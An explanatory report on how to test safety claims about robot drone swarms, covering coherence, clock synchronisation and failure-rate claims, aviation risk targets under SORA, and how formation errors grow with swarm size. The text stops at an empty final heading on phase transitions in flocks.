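# Verifying Safety Claims About Autonomous Robot Swarms

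## What robot swarms are and what is claimed about their safety

A robot swarm is a group of many robots whose collective behaviour comes from each robot acting on local information, meaning what its own sensors detect and what nearby robots transmit. Each robot is called an agent and has its own sensors, computer and controller. No agent holds a plan for the whole group, and no central computer sends one out. Engineers took the idea from ant colonies, fish schools and bird flocks. Intended uses include search and rescue, surveying and military reconnaissance.

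People who build, buy or license robot swarms make or encounter three kinds of safety claim: that the group moves coherently, that its members stay synchronized in time, and that it fails no more often than some very small rate. Judging any of these claims requires knowing what kind of system it describes. The largest drone flights on record were not swarm flights in this sense, though they may look like obvious evidence for such claims.

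### How local rules produce group behaviour

Flocking is the standard example. Suppose a few dozen drones have to cross a field together without a leader. Several times a second each drone broadcasts its position and velocity and receives the same data from its neighbours. Its computer then works out a velocity for the next moment by adding three terms:

$$\text{next velocity} = \text{repulsion} + \text{friction} + \text{self-drive}$$

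The equation comes from *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023), which adapted the first two terms from flocking models. The first term, repulsion, adds a push away from every neighbour closer than a set distance, in proportion to how far inside that distance the neighbour is. With a set distance of 10 metres and a gain of 0.5 per second (figures chosen only for illustration), a neighbour 6 metres away adds a push of 2 metres per second, and a neighbour 11 metres away adds nothing. The friction term reduces any difference in velocity between the drone and a nearby drone that is too large for the distance between them. The self-drive term keeps the drone moving at its preferred speed in a flock, or towards its own destination in traffic.

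The flock forms even though none of these terms describes it. Each drone shifts its velocity towards its neighbours' velocities, and because those neighbours have neighbours of their own, a common heading spreads through the overlapping neighbourhoods while repulsion keeps the drones apart. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) cites a result by Kloetzer and Belta that agents estimating the state of the group from their neighbours alone can reproduce centrally controlled behaviour if their neighbourhoods overlap enough. If the swarm thins out or interference shortens its radio range, the neighbourhoods overlap less, and the same rules may well produce two flocks or none.

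The group behind the equation had earlier flown a flock of 52 drones. In the 2023 work, Balázs and colleagues flew 100 drones outdoors and gave them separate destinations within a circle of 125 metres' radius, so that their paths kept conflicting and the drones had to resolve the conflicts among themselves. They also simulated up to 5,000 agents. They argue that flocking and traffic are fundamentally different tasks, even though the controllers share terms, so a good record at one is weak evidence about the other.

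Behaviour of this kind is "emergent". *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses that word only for group patterns that arise from local perception, decentralised interaction and feedback with the environment. It uses "collective behaviour" for anything robots do jointly, including under central control. An observer can see that behaviour is collective but has to inspect the software to tell whether it is emergent.

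### Scripted fleets

Most drone shows use scripted fleets rather than swarms. Designers compute every path beforehand, and each drone flies the path stored on board. Skybrush, which makes software for such shows, describes the procedure. Designers build the formations in a 3D animation program. The software calculates transitions that keep the drones apart, checks that no drone would have to exceed its physical limits, and writes out position, velocity and light commands for every drone, frame by frame. The crew then tests the compiled plan on simulated drones. During the show, the drones do not communicate with each other and nobody steers them by radio, although operators keep three independent links for interrupting the flight. The drones stay in formation by using a common clock, which each takes from satellite navigation signals, and precise positioning, for which a ground station transmits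 corrections.

A safety check has to cover different things for a swarm than for a scripted fleet, in which each drone follows a stored path. In a scripted fleet, one can compare the paths at every instant before take-off to see whether any two drones are due to come too close. This comparison can't show whether each drone will keep to its path and timing, or whether the weather will let it. A swarm has no stored paths to compare. A gust at one edge moves a few agents, their neighbours respond, and the paths of agents far from the gust may change as well. A safety claim therefore has to hold for every set of paths that the swarm's rules could produce under the stated conditions. Zhou and Hunt count verifiable coordination among the strengths of central planning, and say that pure swarms lack the formal verifiability that industrial certification requires.

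Balázs and colleagues point out that the drones in big scripted displays cannot resolve conflicts in real time, so if one strays into another's path, neither has a rule for avoiding a collision. Checking the script also does not protect a fleet against a single cause that makes many drones fail together, as the losses at shows in Melbourne's Docklands and in Sydney demonstrate.

Some systems will alternate between central planning and swarm behavior. Zhou and Hunt propose groups that follow a central planner while conditions allow and fall back on local rules when they do not. The trigger might be a shortage of bandwidth, computing power, energy or time, a threat such as a corrupted command channel, or a break in the group's structure, as when some robots pass out of radio range inside a building. Each region switches separately, based on a comparison of the drawbacks of central and local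 control. The thresholds for leaving central control and returning to it differ, so that a region near one of them does not keep switching back and forth. This design might be more useful than purely central or purely local control, but its safety is harder to verify. A safety claim must cover the planned mode, the swarm mode and the changeover between them, possibly while drones cross between regions in different modes.

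### How large the groups have been

On 20 May 2026, three Chinese companies set a world record by flying 33,615 drones at once over Dujiangyan, in Sichuan. The Guinness World Records entry, *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*, uses the terms "distributed control" and "a single swarm", which could easily mislead readers because the fleet was scripted. On the same night, 33,605 drones set a second record, listed as *Largest aerial image formed by multirotors/drones*, in a display that included a panda photographing the sky. To form such an image, each drone has to be in an assigned place at an assigned time. "Distributed" is a fair word for a fleet in which every drone carries its own plan and steers itself along it, but neither entry suggests that the drones chose their paths by responding to their neighbours.

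The other large record of the year, for drones flown from a single computer, is also a display record. The company EHang Egret flew 22,580 over Hefei, in Anhui, on 3 February. The previous record, according to Guinness World Records' *Most multirotor/drones airborne simultaneously from a single computer (outdoors)*, was 15,947 in October 2025, so the number rose by about 40% in under four months. UAS Vision's *Record-Breaking Drone Show*, which reprints the Guinness text, reports that 20 drones failed to take off, while BGR's *China Shatters Another World Record With The Largest Drone Show Ever Performed* reports 25, which is roughly one in a thousand in either case. This rate gives a rough indication of how often ordinary hardware fails, but a failure to take off is harmless, and the rate is no guide to failures in the air.

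In a press release that BGR quotes, EHang's parent company concluded from the show that its technology was "fully transferable" to fleets for passenger transport, cargo delivery and firefighting. The positioning, the timekeeping and the routine for getting thousands of aircraft ready in one evening plausibly do transfer. But a flight along stored paths provides no evidence about how aircraft behave in unplanned encounters, which passenger and cargo aircraft would have to handle regularly.

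Guinness World Records' *Most multirotors/drones launched in a week* credits two companies with 71,207 launches at Blue Ridge, Texas, in late September 2026. This total covers three nights and counts drones again each time they were recharged and relaunched. According to Global Times' *How a spectacular aerial show by China-US team brought Chinese drone tech*, the largest single figure in the sky used 10,183 drones and was again scripted: designers turned three-dimensional models into flight paths, assigned the paths to drones and ran repeated simulations to check the separation. No simultaneous flight larger than the one in May seems to have taken place by early December 2026.

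Military swarm trials are far smaller. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reported in 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft. In June, British, American and Australian forces launched up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*.

Some operators have controlled far more than the eight machines typical of these British trials. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reports that one person directed 130 aircraft and ground vehicles at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in an exercise run by the American defence research agency DARPA. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that a second contractor reached 174 platforms and kept a swarm operating for up to three and a half hours. Rediff's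 *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) repeats a claim made by Chinese state television in January 2026 that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. These figures all count machines per operator. They measure how much work the system takes off a person, but not how the machines coordinate, which a safety assessor needs to know first.

Some demonstrations fall between the categories. On 29 August 2026, a Chinese university ran 116 small underwater vehicles together in a swimming pool for 34 minutes. SlashGear's *Chinese Team Earns New World Record Using A Swarm* says the vehicles followed a predetermined route, while Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* stresses that they used cameras to adjust their course. Both accounts can be true because the route was scripted and the vehicles made their corrections locally.

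The usual reference point for strictly decentralised groups is a thousand Kilobots, coin-sized robots that assembled themselves into shapes on a flat surface. Zhou and Hunt call this the canonical case of extreme scale. The hundred drones of Balázs and colleagues are a large group for outdoor flight.

Few robot swarms have been tested outside the laboratory. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) reviewed 330 research papers that presented new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or managing their tasks. Only 8% (about 26 papers) included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% (about 3) included outdoor flights with more than three aircraft. The sample consists of papers tagged "multi-robot" or "swarm" at four conferences over five years. It omits journal articles and unpublished military and company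 work, so the true shares could be somewhat different, but the general picture would change only if the sample were very unrepresentative.

Indoor tests leave out conditions that matter outdoors. Indoors, a motion-capture system typically supplies each robot's position with high precision, and a local wireless network carries the messages. Outdoors there is wind, satellite positioning has larger errors, and small radios lose packets. Phillips and colleagues flew eight aircraft to test a collision checker and found that such details determined whether their method worked.

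### The three kinds of claim

A *coherence* claim is that the agents head the same way or stay together as one group, to some stated degree. A *synchronisation* claim is about the agents' clocks, which must agree for the agents to act together and judge how old a neighbour's message is. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 2 centimetres in a millisecond but 20 metres in a second, so a neighbour whose clock is a second out may be using a badly outdated position. A *failure-rate* claim is about how often something goes wrong, and the rate claimed for the worst outcomes is usually tiny.

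One example will serve for all three. It is invented, and no real product stands behind it:

> A swarm of one million agents stays 99.9% coherent, keeps its clocks within one millisecond, and has fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

A swarm of a million agents would be a thousand times the size of the Kilobot swarm and about thirty times the size of the largest scripted fleet, so no past flight could support this claim.

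The parts of the claim also call for different evidence. With good enough instruments, one can measure coherence and clock agreement while a swarm is operating. But if a swarm has not yet failed, nobody can determine its true failure rate from its logs.

The first is *exposure*, the amount of operation that somebody has observed. One can count it in agent-hours, swarm-hours or flights. The 116 underwater vehicles ran once, for 34 minutes, and built up about 66 agent-hours but only a little over half a swarm-hour. For a million agents the gap is much wider, because one hour of operation is a million agent-hours but still one swarm-hour.

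The second idea is the *confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the observations at a chosen level, usually 95%. If a bus runs on 100 mornings without a breakdown, the bound on its chance of breaking down on any given morning is about 3%. With a 3% chance each morning, independent of the others, 100 mornings without a breakdown would still happen about one time in twenty. With a chance much above 3%, such a run would be too unlikely to accept at the 95% level. The bus may be far more reliable than the bound suggests, but 100 mornings are too few to tell. After 1,000 mornings without a breakdown, the bound would drop to about 0.3%.

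## Writing the claim so that evidence can count against it

Nobody can test the claim about the million-agent swarm as it stands. If two agents collided over an empty field, the maker could reply that the collision was not catastrophic. If they collided in a gale, the maker could add that nobody should have flown the swarm in one, or that those agents had last year's software. Each reply might be fair, but if the maker can choose among them afterwards, no event can contradict the claim. The remedy is to write down seven things before the test flights:

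- the failure event, described closely enough that two people reading the same logs would agree on whether it happened
- the unit of exposure (agent-hours, swarm-hours or flights)
- the operating conditions, with a number for each limit and a way of measuring it
- the swarm size
- the software version
- the confidence level
- the result that would refute the claim

The software version matters because the agents usually run the same code. One update changes every agent at once, so flights before the update are weaker evidence about flights after it.

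Operating conditions are probably the easiest part of a claim to abuse. The drones lost at Docklands were flying in wind above their limit, so the losses would not have counted against a safety claim that covered only permitted wind, even though there were people under the drones. A claim with limits therefore needs a second claim about how reliably the operator keeps the swarm within them.

### The coherence and timing claims, rewritten

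"99.9% coherent" has at least three readings. If it means that 99.9% of the agents fly in roughly the common direction, a thousand agents may be flying anywhere at all. If it means that the swarm holds together 99.9% of the time, the whole swarm may scatter for 3.6 seconds in every hour. The third reading uses the order parameter, a number from 0 to 1 saying how well all the agents' headings agree, and requires it to be at least 0.999. A testable version would be:

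> The order parameter of the agents' headings, measured once a second from the end of forming up to the start of landing, is always at least 0.999. Agents that have stopped reporting still count in the total.

One lower value, beyond measurement error, refutes this.

"Within one millisecond" leaves open what each clock is being compared with. If every clock is within a millisecond of a reference, two agents can be two milliseconds apart. If each agent is only within a millisecond of its neighbours, the differences can add up: across a square formation a thousand agents wide, the clocks at opposite edges could differ by a full second. For avoiding collisions the neighbours matter most, so the rewritten claim could be:

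> The clock offset between any two agents in radio range of each other never exceeds one millisecond, including during the first ten minutes after the loss of satellite signals.

The ten-minute figure is invented, like the rest of the example. If the claim included no such figure, a test with perfect satellite reception would seem to prove it.

### Failures per agent and failures per swarm

"Fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours" does not specify whose hours. Suppose each agent fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per agent-hour, the swarm has $N$ agents, and the failures are independent. Then the expected number of failures in one swarm-hour, and the chance of at least one, are

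$$N\lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - e^{-N\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-7}$ and a million agents, $N\lambda$ is 0.1 and the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% each hour. A single drone with that failure rate would run for over a thousand years, on average, before failing, but the swarm would lose an agent about every ten hours.

The calculation also works in reverse, from the swarm's allowed failure rate to each agent's. If any single agent's failure counts as a failure of the swarm, and the swarm may fail at most $10^{-9}$ times per hour, then each of its $N$ agents may fail at most $10^{-9}/N$ times per hour.

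| Agents | Expected failures per swarm-hour at 10⁻⁷ per agent-hour | Chance of at least one in an hour | Agent rate needed for 10⁻⁹ per swarm-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10⁻¹⁵ |

A rate of $10^{-15}$ per hour is one failure per agent in about 114 billion years. No drone maker can demonstrate such a rate, so a claim of $10^{-9}$ per swarm-hour is only worth discussing if the swarm can lose agents without causing harm.

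The average of 0.1 failures per hour holds whether or not the failures are independent, but the 9.5% figure assumes they are. If agents instead failed in batches of a thousand, the same average would mean one batch every 10,000 hours. A swarm that loses a single agent every ten hours has the same average, so the average alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

Crashes per flight is sometimes a better measure than crashes per hour. If most crashes happen at take-off, an operator can lower the hourly rate by making flights longer, without making take-offs safer.

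With the unit settled, the failure claim might read:

> A swarm of 900,000 to 1,000,000 agents, all running software version 4.2, flies in steady wind of up to 8 metres per second, measured at flight height, with satellite navigation available. Under these conditions it has fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per swarm-hour, at 95% confidence. A catastrophic failure is any event in which an agent kills a person, or in which ten or more agents crash within one minute.

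The half of the definition about ten agents crashing within a minute is meant to capture shared causes, such as a gust or a software fault. If agents failed independently at anything like $10^{-7}$ per hour, ten would almost never crash so close together. In practice, a single catastrophic failure would refute the claim. If the true rate were $10^{-9}$ per swarm-hour, the chance of seeing even one in 10,000 swarm-hours would be one in 100,000, so anyone who saw one should conclude that the rate is higher.

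### Where the numerical targets come from

The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation, where engineers sort failures by the severity of their effects and allow each class a maximum frequency. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, applied these classes to a swarm searching for missing people over sparsely populated land, beyond the pilot's sight:

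| Hazard | Severity | Target per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Collision of several drones, in the air or with terrain | Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Somebody takes control of the swarm without authority | Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Uncontrolled crash of one drone | Hazardous | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of the command link | Major | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure to find the missing person | Minor | below 10⁻³ |

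They put a single crash in the second most severe class even though few people live below, because an out-of-control drone might leave its permitted area, enter civil airspace or hit other drones in the fleet.

These figures are not legal requirements, although Giacomossi and colleagues write that the main risk assessment for civil drones imposes quantitative reliability targets. That assessment, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current version, 2.5. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since brought that version into European guidance, and its *Regular update of the AMC and GM* explains the decision.

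SORA does have numerical targets, but different ones. The European text, in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), limits deaths among uninvolved people on the ground to one per million flight hours. It limits mid-air collisions to one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. EASA chose these values so that drones would endanger outsiders no more than manned aviation does.

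An operator does not have to prove these rates directly. The operator looks up a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below, and may lower it with precautions such as a parachute. A second class describes how likely the drone is to meet manned aircraft. The two classes together give a level from I to VI, called the "specific assurance and integrity level" or SAIL. A drone up to 3 metres across, flying over fewer than 500 people per square kilometre without precautions that lower its ground risk class, falls under SAIL IV in all but the riskiest class of airspace. The level determines how strong the evidence must be for each of 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training and reliable design.

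Giacomossi and colleagues also assume SAIL IV. At that level, the objective for system reliability has no numerical failure limit. The designer has to minimise the hazards from probable failures and have a strategy for detecting and managing them. Limits by severity class begin at SAIL V, and even there EASA expresses them in words, such as "extremely improbable" for catastrophic failures. Giacomossi and colleagues nevertheless "adopt" the civil aviation figures, reasoning that SAIL IV already calls for recognised airworthiness standards. This design choice is sensible and stricter than the rule requires.

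The $10^{-9}$ for a collision of several drones has even less basis in SORA, because the current rules set no target rate for collisions between drones, the accident most characteristic of a swarm. EASA leaves collisions between two drones to a future revision. It expects anyone flying many drones at once to have a strategy for keeping them apart, and recommends looking for failures that could affect many of them together.

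The evidence behind the two figures also differs. Giacomossi and colleagues use a reliability model of a single drone, without flight tests, to calculate whether their proposed safety monitor could meet the $10^{-7}$ limit for one crash. For collisions, they give only a diagram of which defences would have to fail together. They do estimate how much corrupted trajectory data would add to the collision risk, but they compare the result with $10^{-7}$ rather than the $10^{-9}$ in their table.

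Safety targets set per flight hour also allow more deaths per hour as a swarm grows. If each of a million agents only just met SORA's limit for deaths on the ground, the swarm would kill one bystander an hour on average. The limit was not designed for such a case, and EASA advises operators whose drones fly in relation to one another to work with their aviation authority to adapt SORA. A safety case for a large swarm should therefore state a limit for the whole swarm as well as for each agent.

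SORA requires evidence from test flights to meet several of the conditions for a testable claim. An operator can support a SAIL III application with 3,000 failure-free test hours, provided the tests covered the full range of intended conditions and followed the same procedures, and the designer has cleared any differences between the tested configuration and the operator's. EASA does not consider this method feasible from SAIL IV upwards.

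### Rules for one pilot and many drones

European rules allow one pilot to fly several drones. On the application form, the operator declares a ratio, such as one pilot to five drones, or a pool of three pilots to ten drones, with procedures that determine who is in command in each phase of flight. The ratio may not exceed the limit in the drone's flight manual. EASA defines "multiple simultaneous operations" as flights under common, centralised management and gives display "swarms" as an example. This report calls those scripted fleets. The definition is a poor fit for a swarm whose agents coordinate among themselves.

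In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule called Part 108 in August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says the operating company would take over responsibility for training, and the people overseeing flights would no longer need a traditional pilot's certificate. One "flight coordinator" could monitor several drones at once, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which has been under government review since 10 July.

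### AERoS and the cloakroom swarm

A target rate limits how often harm may happen, but engineers still have to work out which group behaviours could cause it. Existing robot standards are little help, because they cover the individual robot and not the swarm. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for filling this gap, adapted from guidance on assuring machine learning. Their example is a swarm of robots that takes in, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The process has six stages:

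1. Scoping. The team describes the robots, the room and the job, and looks for hazards to which the whole group contributes, such as robots blocking an important path. It also traces how a fault in one robot could spread through its neighbours.
2. Requirements. The team turns the hazards into numerical limits, for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst case it will accept.
3. Data. The team decides what the tests must cover, for instance floors sloping by up to 20 degrees and equal numbers of trials in each environment. It also fixes what a robot may know: in the cloakroom, nothing from robots more than 5 metres away.
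4. Behaviour. Designers choose rules for the individual robots, by hand, from nature or by artificial evolution, and test whether the intended group behaviour results.
5. Verification. The team picks a method to suit each requirement. Broken wheel motors call for simulation or physical tests, because their physics is hard to capture in a formal model, while a probabilistic model can show how long robots stand still.
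6. Deployment. The team installs the behaviour on real robots, logs the expected differences between the tests and everyday use, and tests again in realistic settings with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

Each stage produces part of the safety case, along with the evidence for that part. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The second stage is the most useful for anyone writing a claim. The cloakroom swarm must have fewer than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults, and fewer than two in a day with faults. At any moment, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary away from the delivery site, where "stationary" means unmoved for more than 10 seconds. In 1,000 seconds without faults, the robots must come within 2 metres of a person fewer than ten times in total. Logs from a single day could show that the swarm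 fails all of these requirements. Establishing that it meets any of them would take more than inspecting one robot.

These requirements still lack some of the seven parts. Abeywickrama and colleagues attach no confidence level to the collision limit. A single collision violates the limit, but a day without collisions is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of about three a day. The limit on close approaches is the same for 50 guests as for 10,000. Another requirement allows high-impact collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. The team would have to count about a million collisions to distinguish so small a rise from random variation, which would take over 2,700 years at one collision a day. Simulation could supply enough data, but only if the simulated robots collide as often as real ones.

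A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the authors checked all but one of them in a simulated copy of their laboratory, a room 4 metres square that would hold 64 robots and boxes at the highest density they allow. They did not check the requirement that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots. That requirement seems the least likely of all to be met at a public event, and the limits on speed and distance near people may well depend on it.

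Later work on the same cloakroom, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), focuses on a few minutes in which robots find items and carry them to a deposit zone. That is a reasonable period for comparing verification methods, but much shorter than the day over which the collision limit applies. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave a worked example of the entire process to future work, so they have shown how to derive requirements for a swarm, but not yet that a swarm meets them.

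## Measuring whether the swarm moves as one group

The rewritten coherence claim requires an order parameter of at least 0.999 at every second of the flight. The order parameter measures only how well the agents' headings align, so it can stay high after the swarm has split in two. An assessor therefore also needs to know whether the agents are still connected, whether they are where they should be, and how close any two have come to each other.

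### Four measures of coherence

To compute the order parameter, draw an arrow of length 1 for each agent, pointing the way it is moving. Add the arrows and divide the length of the result by the number of agents:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{e}_i \right\rVert$$

$P$ is 1 if all agents fly the same way and 0 if their headings cancel exactly. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, call it polarisation and give the baseline for random headings. Random headings rarely cancel exactly, so their average $P$ is about $0.89/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.28 for ten agents and 0.0009 for a million. A score of 0.3 is therefore no evidence of alignment among ten drones, but it would prove some alignment among a million.

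For the million-agent swarm, a $P$ of 0.999 could describe several different situations. Five hundred agents could be flying in exactly the opposite direction to the rest, because 999,500 arrows one way and 500 the other leave a sum of 999,000. Every agent could be about 2.6 degrees off the common heading. Or two halves of the swarm could have headings 5 degrees apart. At 20 metres per second, those halves would separate at 1.7 metres per second and be over a kilometre apart after ten minutes. If they then turned parallel, $P$ would rise to 1 even though they would still be that far apart.

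The score also depends on whether broken agents count. Under the rewritten claim, agents that stop reporting still count in $N$ but add no arrow, so losing more than 1,000 of the million refutes the claim however well the rest align. *Bugs with Features* (2025), a study of fault-tolerant flocking, leaves out faulty robots that are stationary or too slow, because it aims to show that the healthy ones stay ordered. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a swarm with half its robots broken down could score 1 under that rule.

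The second measure is the share of agents in the largest connected group. Link any two agents that can exchange messages, find the largest set in which a chain of links joins every pair, and divide its size by the size of the swarm:

$$C = \frac{N_{\text{largest}}}{N}$$

In the example of the two halves, $C$ would fall from 1 to 0.5 once they were out of radio range. But $C$ gives little warning of a split, because a single agent relaying messages between the halves keeps it at 1 until that agent fails or drifts away.

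For a formation in which each agent has an intended position $\mathbf{x}_i^*$, the usual measure of spread is the root-mean-square distance from it:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_i^*\rVert^2}$$

A flock has no assigned places, so Verdoucq and colleagues measure distances from the centre of the swarm instead. Their measure increases with the number of agents even if the spacing stays the same, so a fair comparison between swarms of different sizes has to allow for this. Stragglers are hard to detect with either measure. If one agent in a million is a kilometre from its place and the rest are exactly in theirs, $D$ is one metre.

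Minimum separation, the smallest distance between any two agents, is the measure closest to the actual danger:

$$d_{\min} = \min_{i\neq j}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert$$

This measure doesn't show whether the group holds together, so a widely scattered swarm will score very well. The score also depends on how often the agents record their positions. The drones of Verdoucq and colleagues sent their positions once a second, accurate to about 10 centimetres, and the researchers fitted smooth curves between the records. Two drones flying towards each other at 5 metres per second each would close 10 metres between records, so a log like this can miss a near collision.

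### What to report besides the average

Verdoucq and colleagues recorded a swarm that split while its headings stayed aligned. They flew ten quadcopters near Bordeaux in April 2025, in winds of around 20 kilometres per hour with gusts up to 33. Each drone responded only to the two neighbours with the most influence on it. Its commands passed through a ground station, so the flights did not test direct radio links between drones. An eleventh drone then flew at the centre of the swarm as an intruder. The swarm split vertically into two groups and closed up again about five seconds after the intruder had gone. When the drones' tendency to align was strong, the order parameter dipped only slightly during the split, so someone reading that number alone would probably have missed it.

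Averages over time hide a different problem. Ten breaks of one second each and one break of ten seconds lower the average equally, but in ten seconds an agent at 20 metres per second flies 200 metres, far enough to leave the group altogether. A useful report would therefore give, for each flight:

- the lowest $P$, and the longest unbroken period below the limit
- the number of agents more than a stated angle off the common heading, and how long the worst of them stayed there
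- the lowest $C$, the number of agents outside the largest group, and the time they took to rejoin
- the full distribution of distances from the intended positions, including the maximum
- the smallest separation, and how often any pair came closer than a stated limit

The maximum matters because percentiles leave out many agents in a large swarm. The 99.9th percentile of a million agents excludes the worst thousand. Minimum separation tends to shrink with longer flights and larger swarms because agents have more chances to come close to each other, so reports should give flight time and swarm size alongside it.

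Reports should also state which parts of the flight they cover. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) measures cohesion, separation and alignment on small Crazyflie quadcopters only in steady flight, excluding data from take-off, landing and initial positioning to avoid errors from those phases. The rewritten claim also excludes them, since it applies only after the swarm has formed up and before it starts to land. A safety case would need separate limits for those phases.

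### How errors grow in a large formation

Measuring any of these at one swarm size does not give its value at another. *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2011) is the standard analysis for formations in which each vehicle has a fixed place. It examines whether vehicles that react only to their neighbours can hold a large formation together.

Their model has $M$ identical vehicles arranged in a line, a flat grid or a three-dimensional grid. All of them should move at the same velocity with equal spacing. Random pushes $w_k$ disturb each vehicle $k$, and its controller responds with an acceleration $u_k$:

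$$\ddot{x}_k = u_k + w_k$$

In a line, a typical controller looks one vehicle ahead and one behind. Writing $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{v}$ for a vehicle's errors in position and velocity, it computes

$$u_k = g\,(\tilde{x}_{k-1}+\tilde{x}_{k+1}-2\tilde{x}_k) + f\,(\tilde{v}_{k-1}+\tilde{v}_{k+1}-2\tilde{v}_k) + g_o\tilde{x}_k + f_o\tilde{v}_k.$$

The brackets after $g$ and $f$ sum the differences between the vehicle and its two neighbours, which a camera or ranging radio can measure. The terms with $g_o$ and $f_o$ depend on the vehicle's absolute position and velocity, for instance from satellite navigation.

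Bamieh and colleagues distinguish local error from whole-formation error. Local error is the variance of the spacing between neighbours. Whole-formation error can be measured as the variance of the distance between the two vehicles farthest apart, or of each vehicle's deviation from the average. Both versions grow at the same rate, which the table gives without constant factors.

| What each vehicle measures | Line | Flat grid | Three-dimensional grid |
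|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position and velocity | bounded | bounded | bounded |
| One absolute, the other relative to neighbours | $M$ | $\log M$ | bounded |
| Both relative to neighbours only | $M^3$ | $M$ | $M^{1/3}$ |

These are variances, so the typical error in metres is their square root. If vehicles measure only relative to their neighbours, and the formation grows from a thousand vehicles to a million, the typical whole-formation error grows about 30,000-fold in a line, 30-fold in a flat grid and 3-fold in a three-dimensional grid.

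A line does so badly because small errors in the gaps can add up along its length. If a line of 1,000 vehicles is 100 metres too long, each gap is only about 10 centimetres too wide, and controllers that measure only the gaps hardly react. When Bamieh and colleagues simulated a line of 100 vehicles, the whole formation slowly stretched and shrank like an accordion while the gaps looked well controlled. In a grid, many paths connect any two vehicles, so the random errors along them partly average out.

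They call this accordion motion "not a safety issue" because neighbours keep their distance. Their results support this only in part, because local error also grows if the vehicles measure only relative to their neighbours, in proportion to $M$ in a line and to $\log M$ in a flat grid. In a line, the typical spacing error would be about 100 times larger with a million vehicles than with a hundred, so a safety margin chosen for the small formation might not be enough for the large one.

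Stronger corrections can offset the growth, but only if their strength increases without limit as the formation gets larger. Bamieh and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no memoryless linear controller with only local information and limited control effort can beat these growth rates.

The table shows how a satellite outage could affect a drone swarm. With good satellite reception, the swarm is in the top row, where size does not matter much. Without it, the drones may have only relative measurements. Air resistance then helps because it acts like a measurement of absolute velocity, which moves the swarm up to the middle row. But drag resists motion through the air rather than over the ground, so this effect is less dependable in wind. Anyone claiming coherence for a large formation should test it with satellite navigation switched off, unless the claim excludes outages.

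These results rest on strict assumptions. The grid wraps around so that it has no edges, every vehicle runs the same controller, neighbours never change, and each vehicle reacts only to others within a fixed range. The random pushes are independent, whereas a real gust pushes many drones at once. The results also assume that vehicles react symmetrically to both sides and control each direction separately, mainly to simplify the calculation.

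Later work has relaxed several of these assumptions. *Optimal Control of Vehicular Formations with Nearest Neighbor Interactions* (2011) lets the strength of the corrections vary along the line. With a fixed penalty on control effort, the whole-formation error still grew as the formation got larger. *On Fundamental Limitations of Dynamic Feedback Control in Regular Large-Scale Networks* (2017) studies controllers with memory, and *Noise-Induced Limitations to the Scalability of Distributed Integral Control* (2018) studies how noise limits controllers that add up past errors.

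Replacing the grid with a random network can change the results more. *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks* (2019) simulated random networks in which one vehicle suddenly slowed down. Networks of 20 and of 100 vehicles both recovered within 20 seconds. When one vehicle acted as a leader that ignored the others, recovery took about 4 times as long in the smaller network and about 20 times as long in the larger. Adding a leader, which may seem an easy way to keep a swarm together, made recovery depend heavily on the swarm's size in these simulations.

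Engineers often test lines of vehicles for "string stability", meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes down the line. *Generalized String-Stability Criteria for Consensus Protocols* (2026) derives a low-frequency gain of $1/r$, where $r$ expresses how rich the communication is, and finds that string stability requires $r$ to be at least 2. A line can pass this test without being coherent, as the accordion-like line of Bamieh and colleagues did.

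### Phase transitions in flocks

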